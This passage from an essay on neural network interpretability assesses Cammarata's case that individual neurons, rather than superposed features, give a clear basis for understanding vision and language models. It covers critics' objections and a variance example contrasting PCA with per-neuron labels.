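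Cammarata also withdraws the example he and Chris Olah used to introduce superposition. They had found a car detector whose output seemed to spread into neurons for dogs, and interpreted this as the network storing the car in a combination of neurons for a later layer to use. Cammarata now says no later neuron reads that combination. In the example of A, B and C, the attributes are useful only because the next layer can read them out. Without this readout, overlapping responses don't show that the network is storing anything.

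The retrained networks are good evidence that confusing neurons aren't inevitable in a network of this size. They are weaker evidence about the original network, since a different architecture may have led to a different solution. Colin and colleagues' results also suggest that a newer design isn't enough by itself to make neurons clear. ResNet-50 came after InceptionV1, but people still found its learned directions clearer than its neurons, especially in deep layers. Running their experiment on Cammarata's retrained network would test whether its neurons are as clear as learned directions, using people's ability to recognise patterns in new images instead of one person's judgement.

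### Objections to the essay

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found Cammarata's work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture. According to IBTimes UK, he objected that Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose and that several of the examples still look polysemantic.

The definition is broad. Cammarata would treat a neuron with two or three meanings as having one group of meanings, because the network presumably treats them as similar. But if a shared history in training or a loose resemblance is enough to group meanings, it is hard to say what would count as a polysemantic neuron. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper that Cammarata co-wrote, acknowledges that calling a neuron polysemantic can depend on what counts as one concept. It focuses instead on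 what a neuron does in the network, tracing what drives it and how later neurons use it.

Nanda is also concerned, according to Hindustan Times, that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. A V-shape neuron may have a different effect when some other neuron is also active, and researchers couldn't tell this from its label. The same concern applies to principal components and sparse autoencoder features, so it doesn't favour them over single neurons. Whichever of these they label, researchers have reason to measure how much of the network's behaviour the labels can reproduce.

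Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems easier, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). That seems too harsh for the part about vision, since retraining the networks tests a clear prediction of superposition and other researchers can repeat the experiment.

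Evidence from language models also favours single neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons provide as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases.

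Shone and Dunlap studied what a neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it respond. The same approach would suit the cat and car neuron. Researchers could switch it off while the network processes images of cats, cars, pool tables and flames, and record which outputs change. If only the outputs for cats and cars change, the network may make little use of the neuron's response to other V shapes. If recognition of many pointed objects gets worse, the new label describes the neuron's role as well as its inputs.

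### One attribute per neuron, with shared variance

Each neuron can have an accurate label even if the group has a simpler description, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. *Curve Detectors* describes its neurons as having no meaningful second function, and the family as covering all orientations. A neuron can therefore be labelled precisely, for example as "curve facing upwards", while orientation describes what varies across the family.

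Even neurons with completely different labels can share an important source of variance. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons, each with a variance of 1. An attribute of its own explains 90% of each neuron's variance, and one attribute common to all of them, such as contrast, explains the other 10%. The 1,001 attributes vary independently. The shares then look like this:

| Attribute | Share of one neuron's variance | Share of the layer's variance |
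|---|---|---|
| The neuron's own attribute | 90% | 0.09% |
| The common attribute | 10% | 10% |

Someone who studied the neurons one at a time would be right to label each with its own attribute. PCA would put the common attribute first, because the first component would have about 112 times the variance of any other. The remaining 999 components would all have the same variance, so PCA could not separate the neurons' own attributes from one another. Finding those would require examining the neurons individually or using a method such as ICA that doesn't rely on variance alone.
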